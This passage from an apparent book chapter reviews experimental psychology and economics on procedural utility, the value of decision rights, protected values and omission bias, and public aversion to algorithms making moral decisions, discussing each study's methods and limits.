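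Some survey evidence suggests that people value the process as well as the result. Benz and Frey found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees with the same earnings and workload. Frey and Stutzer found that people in Swiss cantons with more rights to take part in political decisions were more satisfied with their lives, and that better political decisions did not account for all of the difference. Neither finding establishes the direction of causation. For example, people who enjoy independence are more likely to start a business, and they might have been satisfied as employees too.

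If procedural utility exists, process and outcome conflict less, because a maximizer that aims at well-being could count the pleasure of having a choice as part of the outcome. This idea is simpler than the economist Amartya Sen's theory of preferences over processes. But procedural utility covers only processes that affect how people feel. The patient whom the clinic deceives may never find out, and then she feels no worse.

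### The price of a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what people would pay to keep a decision. Each participant played a manager who could make a decision about a project or hand it to a subordinate. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. Each manager stated the minimum effort the subordinate would have to put in for the manager to hand over the decision.

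At that level of effort, the manager should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away. To him, each option is a lottery with certain chances of certain sums of money. The researchers later offered him the two lotteries with no decision attached and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to him. Suppose he valued the lottery from keeping the decision at 100 and the one from giving it away at 115. He had treated the two options as equal when the first also let him decide, so the right to decide must have been worth 15 to him.

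A large majority of participants valued the right to decide for more than the money it could bring them. On average, they gave the decision away only when the lottery they got by doing so was worth about a sixth more than the one they got by keeping it. Because the researchers used each participant's own valuations of the lotteries, a general dislike of gambling can't explain the gap.

### Freedom of choice against gains and losses

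People might care less about freedom when they stand to lose money. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) tested this with American undergraduates in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*. In their first experiment, 79 students played a trainee salesperson under two simulated managers. One let them decide how to approach each customer, and the other gave orders and made them repeat the trial until they obeyed. The sales results were random and identical under both managers. Students were more satisfied with a gain when they had chosen freely (7.14 on a nine-point scale, against 6.59), but the difference for losses was not statistically significant (2.43 against 2.26).

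In the second experiment, another 108 students drew cards worth $1 to $9 from four decks, again under a permissive manager and a controlling one. The researchers told them that most people averaged $5, so that anything less would feel like a loss. The students then imagined repeating the game and considered 36 pairs of job offers, in which the controlling manager always paid more.

| Extra pay from the controlling manager | Students who chose the permissive manager |
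|---|---|
| $1 | 64% |
| $2 | 36% |
| $8 | 7% |

They also chose the permissive manager less often when both offers were below $5 (30%) than when both were above it (38%). The difference is real but modest, and the "losses" were mild, since a student with $3 still had $3 more than before.

DeCaro and colleagues fitted a simple model to the choices in which freedom cost $1. In the model, freedom adds a bonus b to the permissive manager's offer, and the probability of choosing that offer is

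1 / (1 + e^−(b − 1))

where the 1 subtracted from b is the dollar given up. If freedom were worth nothing (b = 0), 27% would choose the permissive manager, merely because people's choices are a little erratic. The best-fitting bonus was 1.79 when both offers were gains, which gives 69%, and 1.40 when both were losses, which gives 60%. Freedom was therefore worth somewhere between one and two dollars to a typical student, which fits the fact that most of them chose it at a price of $1 and most gave it up at $2.

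These figures probably overstate the value of freedom alone. The controlling manager was also rude ("Always do as I say"), and students rated him as much less fair and accepting, so they may have been paying to avoid an unpleasant boss. In the first experiment, some students also had a computer choose for them at random, and they were about as satisfied as they were under either manager. The job offers were also imaginary, so no student lost money by choosing one.

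### Reputation, punishment and future treatment

A responder who rejects a low offer might want a reputation as someone who won't be pushed around. This is sensible in ordinary life, where a person who accepts bad treatment once may get more of it, so rejection can be a way to get better outcomes later. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, tested this explanation by hiding responders' reactions from proposers in one version of a small ultimatum game. Proposers could not learn anything from a rejection in that version, but rejection rates were still high. However, people may bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory, and hiding their reactions does not remove those habits.

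Punishment better explains the ultimatum results. *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) describes a game in which one player could give money to a second player or take it away, and the second could then reward or punish the first. The first player chose the move in one version, and dice decided it in another. Second players reacted much more strongly when the first player had chosen. They were apparently responding to the intention behind the move as well as to the money they gained or lost.

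If responders in the ultimatum game reject low offers to punish greed, they aren't giving up money for a better process. The proposer has already behaved badly, and rejecting the offer only gets revenge. These responders do care how the offer came about, but someone who only wants to punish greed has no reason to object to a maximizer with good aims. The evidence from Chlaß and colleagues and from Bartling and colleagues is more useful here, because their participants paid for the process itself and had nobody to punish.

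Expectations about future treatment are harder to rule out in some of the other studies. DeCaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Tyler in which retirees chose between two imaginary investment plans. One promised an average return and let them discuss their needs with an adviser, and the other promised an above-average return with no discussion. Most (62%) chose the first plan. Some of them may have enjoyed having a say, but others may have thought that an adviser who knew their needs would look after them better in later years.

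The students with the job offers could have had a similar motive. During the card game, the best deck paid an average of $8.47 a card and the two worst paid $1.60. The permissive manager let students stick to the best deck once they had found it, while the controlling manager sent them to all four equally often. The job offers stated the pay, so students could no longer earn more by having freedom, but some may still have favoured the manager they had done well under.

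### When people stop paying

People give up only small amounts. A responder who rejects the 8–2 split loses 2 units, and more than half of responders accepted it even when the proposer could have offered an equal split. According to the Wikipedia article *Ultimatum game*, people reject unfair offers less often as the sum at stake grows.

People also give up choices for reasons other than money. DeCaro and colleagues cite research in which participants handed control to someone more skilled when mistakes would mean painful shocks, and a survey in which Americans who felt more threatened by terrorism were more willing to trade civil liberties for security. In another study, 82% of people did not want to decide which of two sick children would get a bone marrow transplant and which would die, and preferred to leave it to fate.

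This is a problem for step 4 of the argument, the claim that people will object to a maximizer even when its result is better. Most participants in these experiments cared about the process, but they would give up a better process for a big enough improvement in the result. A maximizer may therefore meet a lot of resistance if its results are only slightly better than a more considerate decision maker's, but little if they are much better.

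These experiments are only loosely comparable to moral decisions. Participants gave up their own money, usually a few dollars, whereas someone who rejects the clinic's deceptive plan in favour of the honest one gives up five other people's lives. The experiments don't show whether people would be more or less willing to do that. They also mostly measured what people would give up to have a say or a choice, rather than to avoid lies or harm.

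Even so, a few students chose the permissive manager at every price. About 8 of the 108 preferred the permissive manager at $1 to the controlling one at $9, although the model fitted to choices where that preference cost less predicts that well under 1% would. Some of them may have answered carelessly. But DeCaro and colleagues cite a study in which most people would not sell their right to vote at any price, even though a single vote almost never decides an election.

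## Why do people refuse some acts whatever the benefit?

Someone who would not sell their vote at any price has a *protected value*. Such values could still support step 4 of the argument, the claim that people will object to a maximizer even when its result is better. If people regard some acts as forbidden whatever the benefit, they will object to a maximizer that commits those acts even if its results are better. Research on protected values is also closer to the case of the clinic's lie than research on hearings and bosses, because researchers ask people about doing harm.

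To identify protected values, researchers usually name an act, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and ask participants to choose one of three answers: they have no objection to it, they would accept it if the benefits were great enough, or they would not accept it however great the benefits. Anyone who chooses the last answer counts as having a protected value. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that people give this answer because they hold deontological rules about acts.

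### Rules or infinite values

A simpler explanation would be that people place an infinite value on some outcomes. Suppose someone considers the loss of an ancient forest infinitely bad. In the maximizer's formula, V(o) is then minus infinity for any outcome where the forest is lost. Minus infinity times any probability above zero is still minus infinity, so this person must refuse a one-in-ten-million risk to the forest as firmly as they would refuse to burn it down. They must also spend everything they have to protect it.

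Nobody acts as if a value were infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) point out in *Attending to Moral Values* that even a devoted parent would not break into a closed pharmacy for a thermometer to check whether a child has a fever. A person with two infinite values would also be unable to choose between them. Infinite values also cause trouble for governments that use surveys to set policy. Baron and Leshner (2000) explain in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if a single respondent says a forest is worth an infinite amount of tax, the average answer is infinite, whatever everybody else says.

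A rule such as "Do not destroy forests" has none of these consequences. It limits what a person may do without assigning a value to forests, and most people can obey it simply by leaving trees alone. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint. Baron and Spranca argue that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results.

### What a rule about acts predicts

Both explanations predict that people will refuse to sell a forest for money, so Baron and Spranca worked out what else should be true of protected values if they come from rules about acts.

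If people object to an act because it breaks a rule, they should care little about how much harm it does, since destroying a large forest in one act breaks the rule once, just as destroying a small one does. Baron and Spranca tested this by asking whether causing twice as much of a harm is worse or equally wrong. People with a protected value for forests say more often than others that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. However, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, also found a weak tendency for people with protected values to care less about the number of acts. A rule about acts doesn't explain that, since breaking a rule twice is presumably worse than breaking it once.

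Protected values should also make people care particularly about what they do themselves, which philosophers call *agent relativity*. Baron and Spranca asked participants to imagine that they could buy a share in a company that does something they object to, such as destroying forests. It is the last share in a special offer, and another buyer will take it if they don't, so refusing would not affect the price or save any trees. People with a protected value for forests still say they should not buy it.

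This case is like the choice between the clinic's two plans that save 90 patients. The forest fares equally well either way, so someone who cared only about forests would be indifferent, and someone who also wanted money would buy the share. Some participants may have doubted that another buyer would step in, but the question gave them little reason to think that refusing would help the forest.

A moral rule should apply to everyone, including people who reject it. Researchers test whether people see a rule this way by asking if others have an obligation even if they do not think so or do not want to fulfil it. In a study of 78 students by the psychologists Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin, those with more protected values also recognized more such obligations (a correlation of 0.44).

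Baron and Spranca also predicted anger. A person who only wants a high price for a forest has no reason to resent a low offer, since they can turn it down or ask for more. But a person who thinks selling the forest would be wrong sees any offer as a proposal to do something wrong. Participants did report anger at the thought of people violating their protected values.

Finally, absolute rules should lead people to deny that the trade-off is necessary. Someone with two such rules cannot obey both if they conflict, and so is tempted to believe that they never do. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being President of the United States and choosing between cuts to two government programmes, such as famine relief in Africa and the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. When participants had a protected value for both programmes, they said in 23% of cases that such choices are always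 avoidable, compared with 12% when they had a protected value for neither.

Lim and Baron, in *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States* (1997), looked for all these properties by giving 58 Malaysian, 90 Singaporean and 66 American students a questionnaire about twenty acts. The students in each country disagreed about which values to protect, but their protected values had the predicted properties in all three countries. Neither posturing nor simple strength of feeling seemed to explain the answers. To test agent relativity, the study asked whether it is wrong to own any investment in a company or government that does the act in question. This test is less strict than the case of the last share, since someone could agree because they think investors help such companies grow.

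### Destroying one forest to save others

Baron and Spranca expected protected values to go with *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. They reasoned that a rule against destroying forests would apply even when breaking it would save more forest.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave participants pairs of cases in which someone either caused a harm or let it happen, with the same intentions, motives and consequences. They often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, and those who did tended to say that omissions do not cause outcomes. A few participants would accept a greater harm to avoid acting.

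Ritov and Baron connected omission bias to protected values. In one of their problems, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam, and then gave the largest number of species they would be willing to lose by opening it. Dividing that number by 20 gives a threshold. Someone who only counts species should accept losing up to 19, which gives a threshold of 0.95, while someone who refuses to wipe out a single species has a threshold of 0. People with a protected value for species had lower thresholds than people without one.

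In another problem, a logging company has the rights to 1,000 square miles of old forest and offers to exchange them for the rights to 100 square miles of similar forest in a national park. Participants with a protected value for forests were less willing to accept the exchange, although refusing it meant that the company would cut down ten times as much forest.

Refusing to exchange some forests for others is better evidence that people follow rules about acts than any refusal to take money, because a person who valued forests above everything else would accept the exchange.

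The link is reliable but not very strong. Baron and Leshner gave 63 people eight problems of this kind and found a correlation of −0.35 between the number of protected values a person had and that person's average threshold. Protected values accounted for about 12% of the variation in thresholds. Baron and Ritov (2009) found the link again in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*. They also changed participants' apparent emotional responses without affecting their protected values or omission bias, which suggests that emotion is not the only cause.

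People may also refuse the exchange for other reasons. In an unpublished study, Tanner, Medin and Chun-Hui Miao asked participants to explain their choices. Many who kept the national park said that it might have historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to protect parks from loggers. Few said that it would be wrong to give up a forest. Historical or sentimental value is a reason about outcomes, even though the problem describes the trees and scenery in the two areas as much the same.

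Some people would not destroy a forest for economic gain but would do so to prevent an economic loss. A plain rule against destroying forests would forbid both, so perhaps their rule is narrower and forbids destroying forests for profit. The word "bias" reflects Baron's view that these judgements are errors, which is a separate question from whether people make them.

### Weighing a life against money

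The fish and forest problems mainly test what people think of the means. In an experiment that Iliev and colleagues describe, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues (2000) studied how people react to deliberation. Participants read about a hospital administrator who faced a taboo trade-off between saving the life of a boy named Johnny and saving the hospital $1 million.

Participants disliked the administrator more if he chose the money over Johnny, and more still if he chose it slowly and with difficulty. The quick and slow decisions differed only in how he reached his choice. Johnny lost and the hospital kept its million in both cases, so neither the outcome nor the means can explain the extra dislike.

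In another version, the administrator had to choose between Johnny and a second boy. Tetlock calls this a *tragic trade-off* because both sides are sacred. Participants preferred him to decide slowly, whichever boy he chose, and judged him more favourably than when he traded Johnny for money.

One explanation is that people object to the weighing itself, and object more the longer it goes on. Tetlock found that even thinking about a forbidden trade-off can leave people feeling morally tainted. Participants who had evaluated trades of human life for money were later more willing to sign up as organ donors, as if to make amends. But people might also treat the time the administrator takes as a clue to his character. If he hesitates and then chooses the money over Johnny, he apparently understood what he was doing to the boy and did it anyway. Hesitating between two boys, by contrast, suggests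 that he cares about both.

The experiment supports the complaint about deliberation, but it is hard to apply to someone who maximizes by formula. If the clinic's director has already set a dollar value on a life, she can make each decision without deliberating. Tetlock's participants might have found her either less offensive or much more offensive than a man who agonizes and then takes the money.

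People may be uncomfortable with taboo trade-offs because they find them strange as well as wrong. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, describes the typical taboo trade-off as a request to express something such as freedom in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars.

Some people accept a taboo trade-off after hearing a different description of it. In a 2005 study, Tetlock questioned people who firmly opposed markets in human organs. He told them that organs would be sold only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor people who needed a transplant would get financial help, and that the rules would stop poverty from driving people to sell. After hearing this, 40% changed their minds. The new details partly turned the trade into one of bodies for lives instead of bodies for money, but they also made the market fairer and more useful, so some of the 40% may simply have been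 responding to a better proposal.

### How firmly people hold protected values

Baron and Leshner suspected that people call an act unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" without first thinking of any great benefits. They compared this to agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of exceptions. In their first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about thirteen acts, then asked them to think of benefits that would make each act acceptable.

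| Act | Students who would not accept it whatever the benefit | Share of these who thought of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A company dumps its rubbish in a local river | 90% | 40% |
| Building a water system with pipes that contain lead | 88% | 39% |
| Doctors take dying patients' organs without consent | 64% | 59% |
| Cutting down all the trees in an old forest | 58% | 69% |
| Eating tuna when tuna boats kill many dolphins | 28% | 79% |
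| Average of all thirteen acts | 57% | 53% |

Students thought of exceptions to about half of their protected values. When they thought of one, they changed their original answer only 23% of the time. Overall, they changed about 10% of their protected answers.

The two acts at the top of the table are odd examples of sacred values. Few people have deep feelings about water pipes, and most would presumably accept lead ones if the alternative were no water. So many students may have refused these acts whatever the benefit because the acts seem pointless as well as harmful, and they couldn't think of a benefit. If so, some of the answers classified as moral rules under the standard question don't reflect moral rules.

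Some people might also have a more complicated view than the question lets them express. They might think that exceptions exist in theory but never in practice, or that people are too bad at recognizing exceptions to be trusted with them. In a second experiment, Baron and Leshner offered 50 people on the internet a longer list of answers that included both views. Participants chose "never happens in the real world" in only 7% of cases and "people can't recognize the exceptions" in 9%. In 28% of cases, they said the act was wrong as a general rule but allowed exceptions, and in 38% they said they could imagine no situation in which it was acceptable. The longer list reduced the number of absolute refusals, but many remained.

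The largest change came in the experiment with 63 people, where the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% after participants tried to think of exceptions. The share barely changed for acts they had not been asked to reconsider (46% before and 47% after). Most of the exceptions they thought of involved exchanging like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species. Someone who says "no matter how great the benefits" may therefore be thinking mainly of money. But participants had already answered problems about like-for-like exchanges, which may have suggested those exceptions to them.

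Protected values also gave way when they conflicted with each other. When the imaginary presidents had to choose between two programmes for which they had protected values, in 66% of cases they did not consider it immoral to cut either one. In this experiment, Baron and Leshner defined protected values loosely enough to include those of people who feared a slippery slope, so some of these values may never have been absolute.

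Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held." "Weakly held" seems too strong, since about seven in ten protected answers survived even the most successful challenge. Other evidence suggests that people do care about these subjects and don't just claim to. Iliev and Medin showed people words in coloured type and asked them to name the colours. Those who considered abortion an important issue were slower when the word was related to abortion, whichever side they were on. The word's meaning drew their attention, and that reaction is hard to fake. But the experiment measured how much people cared, and someone can care a great deal about an issue without having an absolute rule about it.

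### Small risks and small harms

Baron and Leshner then tested the infinite-value explanation by changing the odds. They asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might do harm, such as killing one in a million people who ate it or making a wild plant extinct. It might also bring a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Participants counted as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

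| Chance of the harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Approval rose as the risk fell, both among people with a protected value and among those without one. If people with a protected value considered the harm infinitely bad, the right-hand column would contain only zeros. Still, having a protected value halved the rate of approval even at the lowest risk.

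These results are weaker evidence against the idea of a rule about acts. A rule against causing extinctions doesn't settle whether to accept a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one. Someone who holds the rule can reasonably think that approving the wheat at those odds doesn't break it, just as driving to work isn't killing, even though it carries a small risk of causing a death.

Baron and Leshner also noted that values could still be absolute if people treat a very small chance as no chance at all, so in their last experiment they varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Another 52 people considered ten kinds of harm, including the painful death of dolphins in tuna nets and the loss of a Native American language before anyone had recorded it. The number of times the harm would occur ranged from 1 to 125. Participants were less willing to allow the harm as the number rose,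 and those with protected values responded to the number about as much as those without. This contradicts the prediction of quantity insensitivity, because the amount of harm affects what people with protected values will allow, even if they say it makes no difference.

### Rules that require action

If protected values are rules, some of them should require people to act. Such rules are hard to detect with Ritov and Baron's problems, because acting always does harm in them. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave 78 students four problems in which acting and not acting had equal expected results. In one problem, 720 children have caught a fatal disease from contaminated water, and the available vaccine can itself have fatal side effects. In one version of this problem, vaccinating saves 240 children for certain, while doing nothing gives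 a one-third chance of saving all 720 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Both options save an average of 240 children, so someone who maximizes the expected number saved would be indifferent.

Students with three or four protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for students with one or none. Those who chose to act often cited a duty, such as the duty to do everything one can to help. Those who chose not to act seldom said that acting was forbidden.

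The title of Tanner and Medin's paper is broader than their finding. They counted a student as having a protected value if he or she agreed that people should take the action, such as vaccinating the children, "no matter how small the benefits." This is not the standard question about protected values, and students who agreed with it unsurprisingly tended to vaccinate. The experiment shows that people can have absolute rules in favour of acting, but it does not contradict Ritov and Baron's finding about people whose rules forbid an act.

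Tanner and Medin's other result supports the idea of rules about acts more directly. They described the same outcomes to some students as lives or health saved and to others as lives or health lost, which often reverses people's choices. When the wording was about saving, students with few protected values chose to act 69% of the time if acting had a certain outcome and 13% if it was a gamble. When the wording was about losing, the figures were 31% and 69%. Students with many protected values chose to act more than half the time in all four versions. This makes sense if they were following a rule about the act, which would apply however the outcomes were described. However, the groups were small, with 31 students who had many protected values and 21 who had few.

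### The same problem with a different question

Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students the problems about the dam, the logging company and a famine. Half of them answered as in Ritov and Baron's study, first saying whether they would open the dam if doing so wiped out 2 species, and then giving the largest number of lost species they would accept. The others answered five yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if it wiped out 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species.

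With Ritov and Baron's method, students who had more protected values accepted less harm from acting (a correlation of −0.57), but with the list of questions they accepted more (0.38). With the list, then, students who said that no benefit could justify the extinction of a species tended to be more willing to sacrifice some species to save others.

Bartels and Medin think that people with protected values care about both the act and its results, and that the question affects which one they focus on. A single question about opening the dam makes them think about whether to do harm at all. A list of rising numbers makes them compare amounts, and may also suggest that the researcher expects them to agree to some exchange. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman compared this to owning a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, after deciding to sell, may feel that respecting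 the heirloom means getting the best possible price.

Baron suggested instead that someone who answers yes to all five questions may just prefer acting to doing nothing and ignore the numbers, while someone who answers no to all five may prefer doing nothing. The list would then measure a willingness to act, which Tanner and Medin had also found among people with protected values. Baron and Ritov did not find the reversal in a later internet experiment. The original study had only 37 students in each half, so it is too early to rely on the positive correlation.

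Other research also supports the broader point that people's concern for quantity depends on the question. Iliev and colleagues report that Sonya Sachdeva and Medin used two versions of Baron and Spranca's question about quantity. When asked whether a smaller amount of harm is *less wrong* than a larger amount, people with protected values said yes in only 38% of cases, and people without them in 48%. When asked whether a larger amount is *worse*, the figures were 84% and 74%. The two questions are logically equivalent. Much of the evidence for quantity insensitivity may therefore come from a question that prompts people to think about whether an act is wrong at all.

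### Judging two decisions side by side

In all these problems, participants made the decision themselves. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) instead asked people to judge someone else's decision, as people do when they object to a maximizer. He wrote seven problems in which one official does harm to prevent a greater harm and another refuses. In one, a disease will kill 600 children unless they receive a vaccine that will itself kill 480 of them. One official, Rich, calculates this and vaccinates them. The other, Julie, refuses because she does not want to kill any children, and all 600 die.

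In one study, 48 students read about one official at a time and rated their approval from 1 to 8. They approved less of harmful acts when they had a protected value on the subject (4.30 on average) than when they did not (5.39). Protected values made almost no difference to their approval of officials who refused to act (4.07 and 4.17). The difference was greatest for students who described themselves as relying on intuition.

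Students also said whether each official had broken a moral rule. The more strongly they thought so, the less they approved, especially when they had a protected value (a correlation of −0.84, compared with −0.66 without one). This supports Baron and Spranca, who would expect people with protected values to disapprove of an act because it breaks a rule. But as Bartels acknowledges, an angry student might have given low ratings on both questions.

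About two months later, 32 of the same students judged both officials on a single page. They now strongly preferred the one who acted, whether or not they had a protected value. Seeing that Rich saved 120 more children than Julie apparently outweighed any objection to his action.

In Bartels's descriptions, the official who acts "first calculates" how much harm he will do, while the official who refuses makes no calculation. Some students may have disapproved of the calculation, as Tetlock's work would suggest, rather than of the harm. Acting is also easier to defend in the vaccine problem than in many other cases. The 480 children whom the vaccine kills would have died of the disease anyway, so Rich leaves nobody worse off. The dam, however, kills species that were otherwise safe, and the surgeon in the Transplant case kills a healthy man.

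These experiments cast less doubt on Baron and Spranca's central idea, that people care about their own part in a harm, than on their predictions about absoluteness and quantity. They don't undermine the case of the last share, where refusing saves no trees. That refusal is hard to explain unless people judge what they do as well as what happens. The rules behind such refusals seem strong but not absolute, and how much they count depends on what people are comparing.

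A patient at the clinic might therefore condemn Deceptive 95 after hearing only that the staff lied, but excuse it after learning that the honest plan would have led to five more deaths. Step 4 assumes that people know the maximizer's result is better, and Bartels's students objected least when they could see this for themselves. But his problems, like most of the others, concern forests, animals and medicine, and none of the thirteen acts in Baron and Leshner's interviews was a lie. People may therefore be more or less willing to excuse a lie than these experiments suggest.

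## Do people object to algorithms because algorithms maximize?

Bartels's students judged only human officials. Dietvorst and Bartels asked whether the same kind of objection explains why people distrust algorithms with moral decisions. They define an algorithm as any tool that decides by a fixed series of steps, from an actuarial table to a computer program. They expected people to assume that algorithms maximize, to find maximizing unacceptable in moral decisions, and therefore to object when a company gives such decisions to an algorithm. They tested this in five online studies with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

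### What people expect of an algorithm

In Study 1, 707 people each read about one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, such as how much to charge a customer or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They imagined an employee making the decision and an algorithm making it, and rated three statements about each:

- It would weigh only measurable costs and benefits.
- It would maximize concrete measures of outcomes regardless of all other considerations.
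- It would consider data alone.

Participants expected the algorithm to maximize more than the employee, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was about the same for all seven decisions. The employee's average ratings were slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants expected some maximizing from insurance staff too. Dietvorst and Bartels think people learn to expect maximizing from algorithms through everyday services, such as maps that find the fastest route and dating sites that rank partners by compatibility.

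The three statements don't isolate maximization well. An algorithm that approved claims strictly in order of arrival would consider data alone but wouldn't maximize anything. Some of the 0.83 may therefore reflect the belief that computers work with data.

### Seven decisions by an insurer

In Study 2, another 706 people read that the insurer had always used an employee for one of the seven decisions and was considering an algorithm instead. They imagined being customers and rated whether they would switch to another insurer if it made the change, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch). They also rated their *moral conviction* about the decision, meaning how closely it touched their sense of right and wrong, and how acceptable it would be for the insurer to decide by maximizing.

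| Decision | Intention to switch | Acceptability of maximizing | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers get advertisements | 1.81 | 3.43 | 2.26 |
| When to ask customers to renew | 1.86 | 3.19 | 2.27 |
| Which agent a customer gets | 2.11 | 3.12 | 2.22 |
| How much a customer pays | 2.57 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| Which doctors to recommend | 2.68 | 2.84 | 2.87 |
| Who qualifies for a plan | 2.94 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
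| Whether to cover a medicine | 3.38 | 2.48 | 3.63 |

Participants were more inclined to switch when they found maximizing less acceptable. The correlation across the seven pairs of averages was −0.96. Among individual participants, its magnitude was only 0.41, so their views on maximizing accounted for about 17% of the variation in their intentions. Averages usually correlate more strongly because differences between individuals cancel out.

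Moral conviction also correlated with switching (0.93 across the averages and 0.42 across individuals), but premiums were a partial exception. Participants felt more moral conviction about premiums than about doctors or plans, yet they were less inclined to switch over them. They also found maximizing more acceptable for premiums, perhaps because people expect an insurer to calculate its prices. The differences are small, but they suggest that switching depends on people's views on maximizing as well as on their moral conviction.

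These correlations don't establish that a dislike of maximizing made people want to switch. Participants rated maximizing just after saying whether they would switch, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. One statement they rated was that the insurer could make acceptable decisions "by considering data alone," which is close to asking whether it could use an algorithm.

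### A person or an algorithm that performs equally well

Studies 3a and 3b, with 201 and 405 participants, covered six decisions about which of two groups should receive something, ranging from shop coupons and the last restaurant table to helicopter rescue from a flood. The groups differed only in size, average age and proportion of women. The researchers told participants that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well, then asked which they preferred for each decision.

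The more moral conviction people felt about a decision, the more they preferred a human to make it. The correlation between conviction and preference for the algorithm was −0.95 across the six averages in the first study and −0.92 in the second. Nearly three quarters of the participants whose ratings varied showed the same pattern individually. Average preferences ranged from about 3.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards a human for the decisions that evoked the most moral conviction and slightly towards the algorithm for those that evoked the least.

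In Study 3b, moral conviction still predicted a preference for a human after the researchers took the decision's importance into account. They had asked how important each decision was and how serious a mistake would be. This matters because moral decisions are often important, and people might simply want a human whenever a lot is at stake.

People disagree about whom to rescue first when two groups need the same helicopter, so the meaning of "equally accurate" is unclear. Participants may have ignored the statement or interpreted it in their own way. The researchers also didn't ask about maximizing in either study, so any theory on which people want humans to make moral decisions could explain the results.

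### An employee trained to maximize

In Study 4, Dietvorst and Bartels directly varied whether the decision maker would be trained to maximize. They asked 1,605 people to imagine that the employee who decided which medicines the insurer covers had been promoted, and either a new employee or an algorithm would take over. Some participants also read that the insurer would train the new decision maker to maximize "specific concrete measures of outcomes" by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows the average intention to switch among the 1,500 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

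| New decision maker | No training | Trained to maximize | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 | 0.17 |
| Gap between them | 0.81 | 0.42 | |

Training the employee to maximize raised people's intention to switch about three times as much as training the algorithm did. Dietvorst and Bartels had predicted this, because people who already assume that an algorithm maximizes learn little from hearing that it will. The reaction was moderate, on a scale where 2 meant a slight chance of switching and 3 a moderate chance.

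If people objected to algorithms only because algorithms maximize, they should object just as much to an employee who maximizes to the same degree. The gap between objections to the algorithm and objections to the employee should then disappear when both receive the training. The training reduced it by about half, from 0.81 to 0.42.

Something besides maximization may explain the other half of the gap. But Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect a trained employee to still consider moral rules. For example, an employee told to decide by the numbers might still approve an expensive medicine for a desperate patient. In that case, maximization could explain more than half of the gap, because participants would expect the employee to maximize less than the algorithm. The researchers didn't ask participants how closely they expected the employee to follow the training, so we can't tell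 from this study which explanation is right.

### What was the insurer maximizing?

Study 4 did not specify which outcomes the insurer would maximize. Participants might well have assumed profit, since the decision maker worked for an insurance company and would weigh costs. Someone who expects the insurer to refuse expensive medicines has good reason to leave, whatever they think of maximizing in general, and might not object if the same employee maximized patients' health.

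Research on self-driving cars also suggests that people's reactions to an algorithm depend on its objective. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who found that people want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible, even if that means sacrificing passengers, but want their own car to protect its passengers at all costs.

None of the five studies told participants that the maximizer got better results, so none of them directly tests step 4, the claim that people would object even then. The choices were also hypothetical, and changing insurers takes more effort than choosing an answer in a study. Dietvorst and Bartels also acknowledge that they could not make a decision more or less moral without changing other things about it.

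### Do machines lack the right kind of mind?

People may object to algorithms because they think moral decisions require a mind that can think and feel. Bigman and Gray tested this explanation in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). They distinguish *agency*, the capacity to think and plan, from *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. Participants gave a supercomputer that made parole decisions an average rating of 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience. They gave a human parole committee 3.88 and 3.70.

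In each experiment, some participants rated how acceptable it was for a machine to make a decision, and others rated a human making the same decision.

| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Whether to operate on a child, who then dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Whether to operate on a child, who then recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

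A car accident will probably leave Jason, the child in the last two rows, paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. Participants objected more to the computer even when Jason recovered, so a bad result doesn't fully explain their objection.

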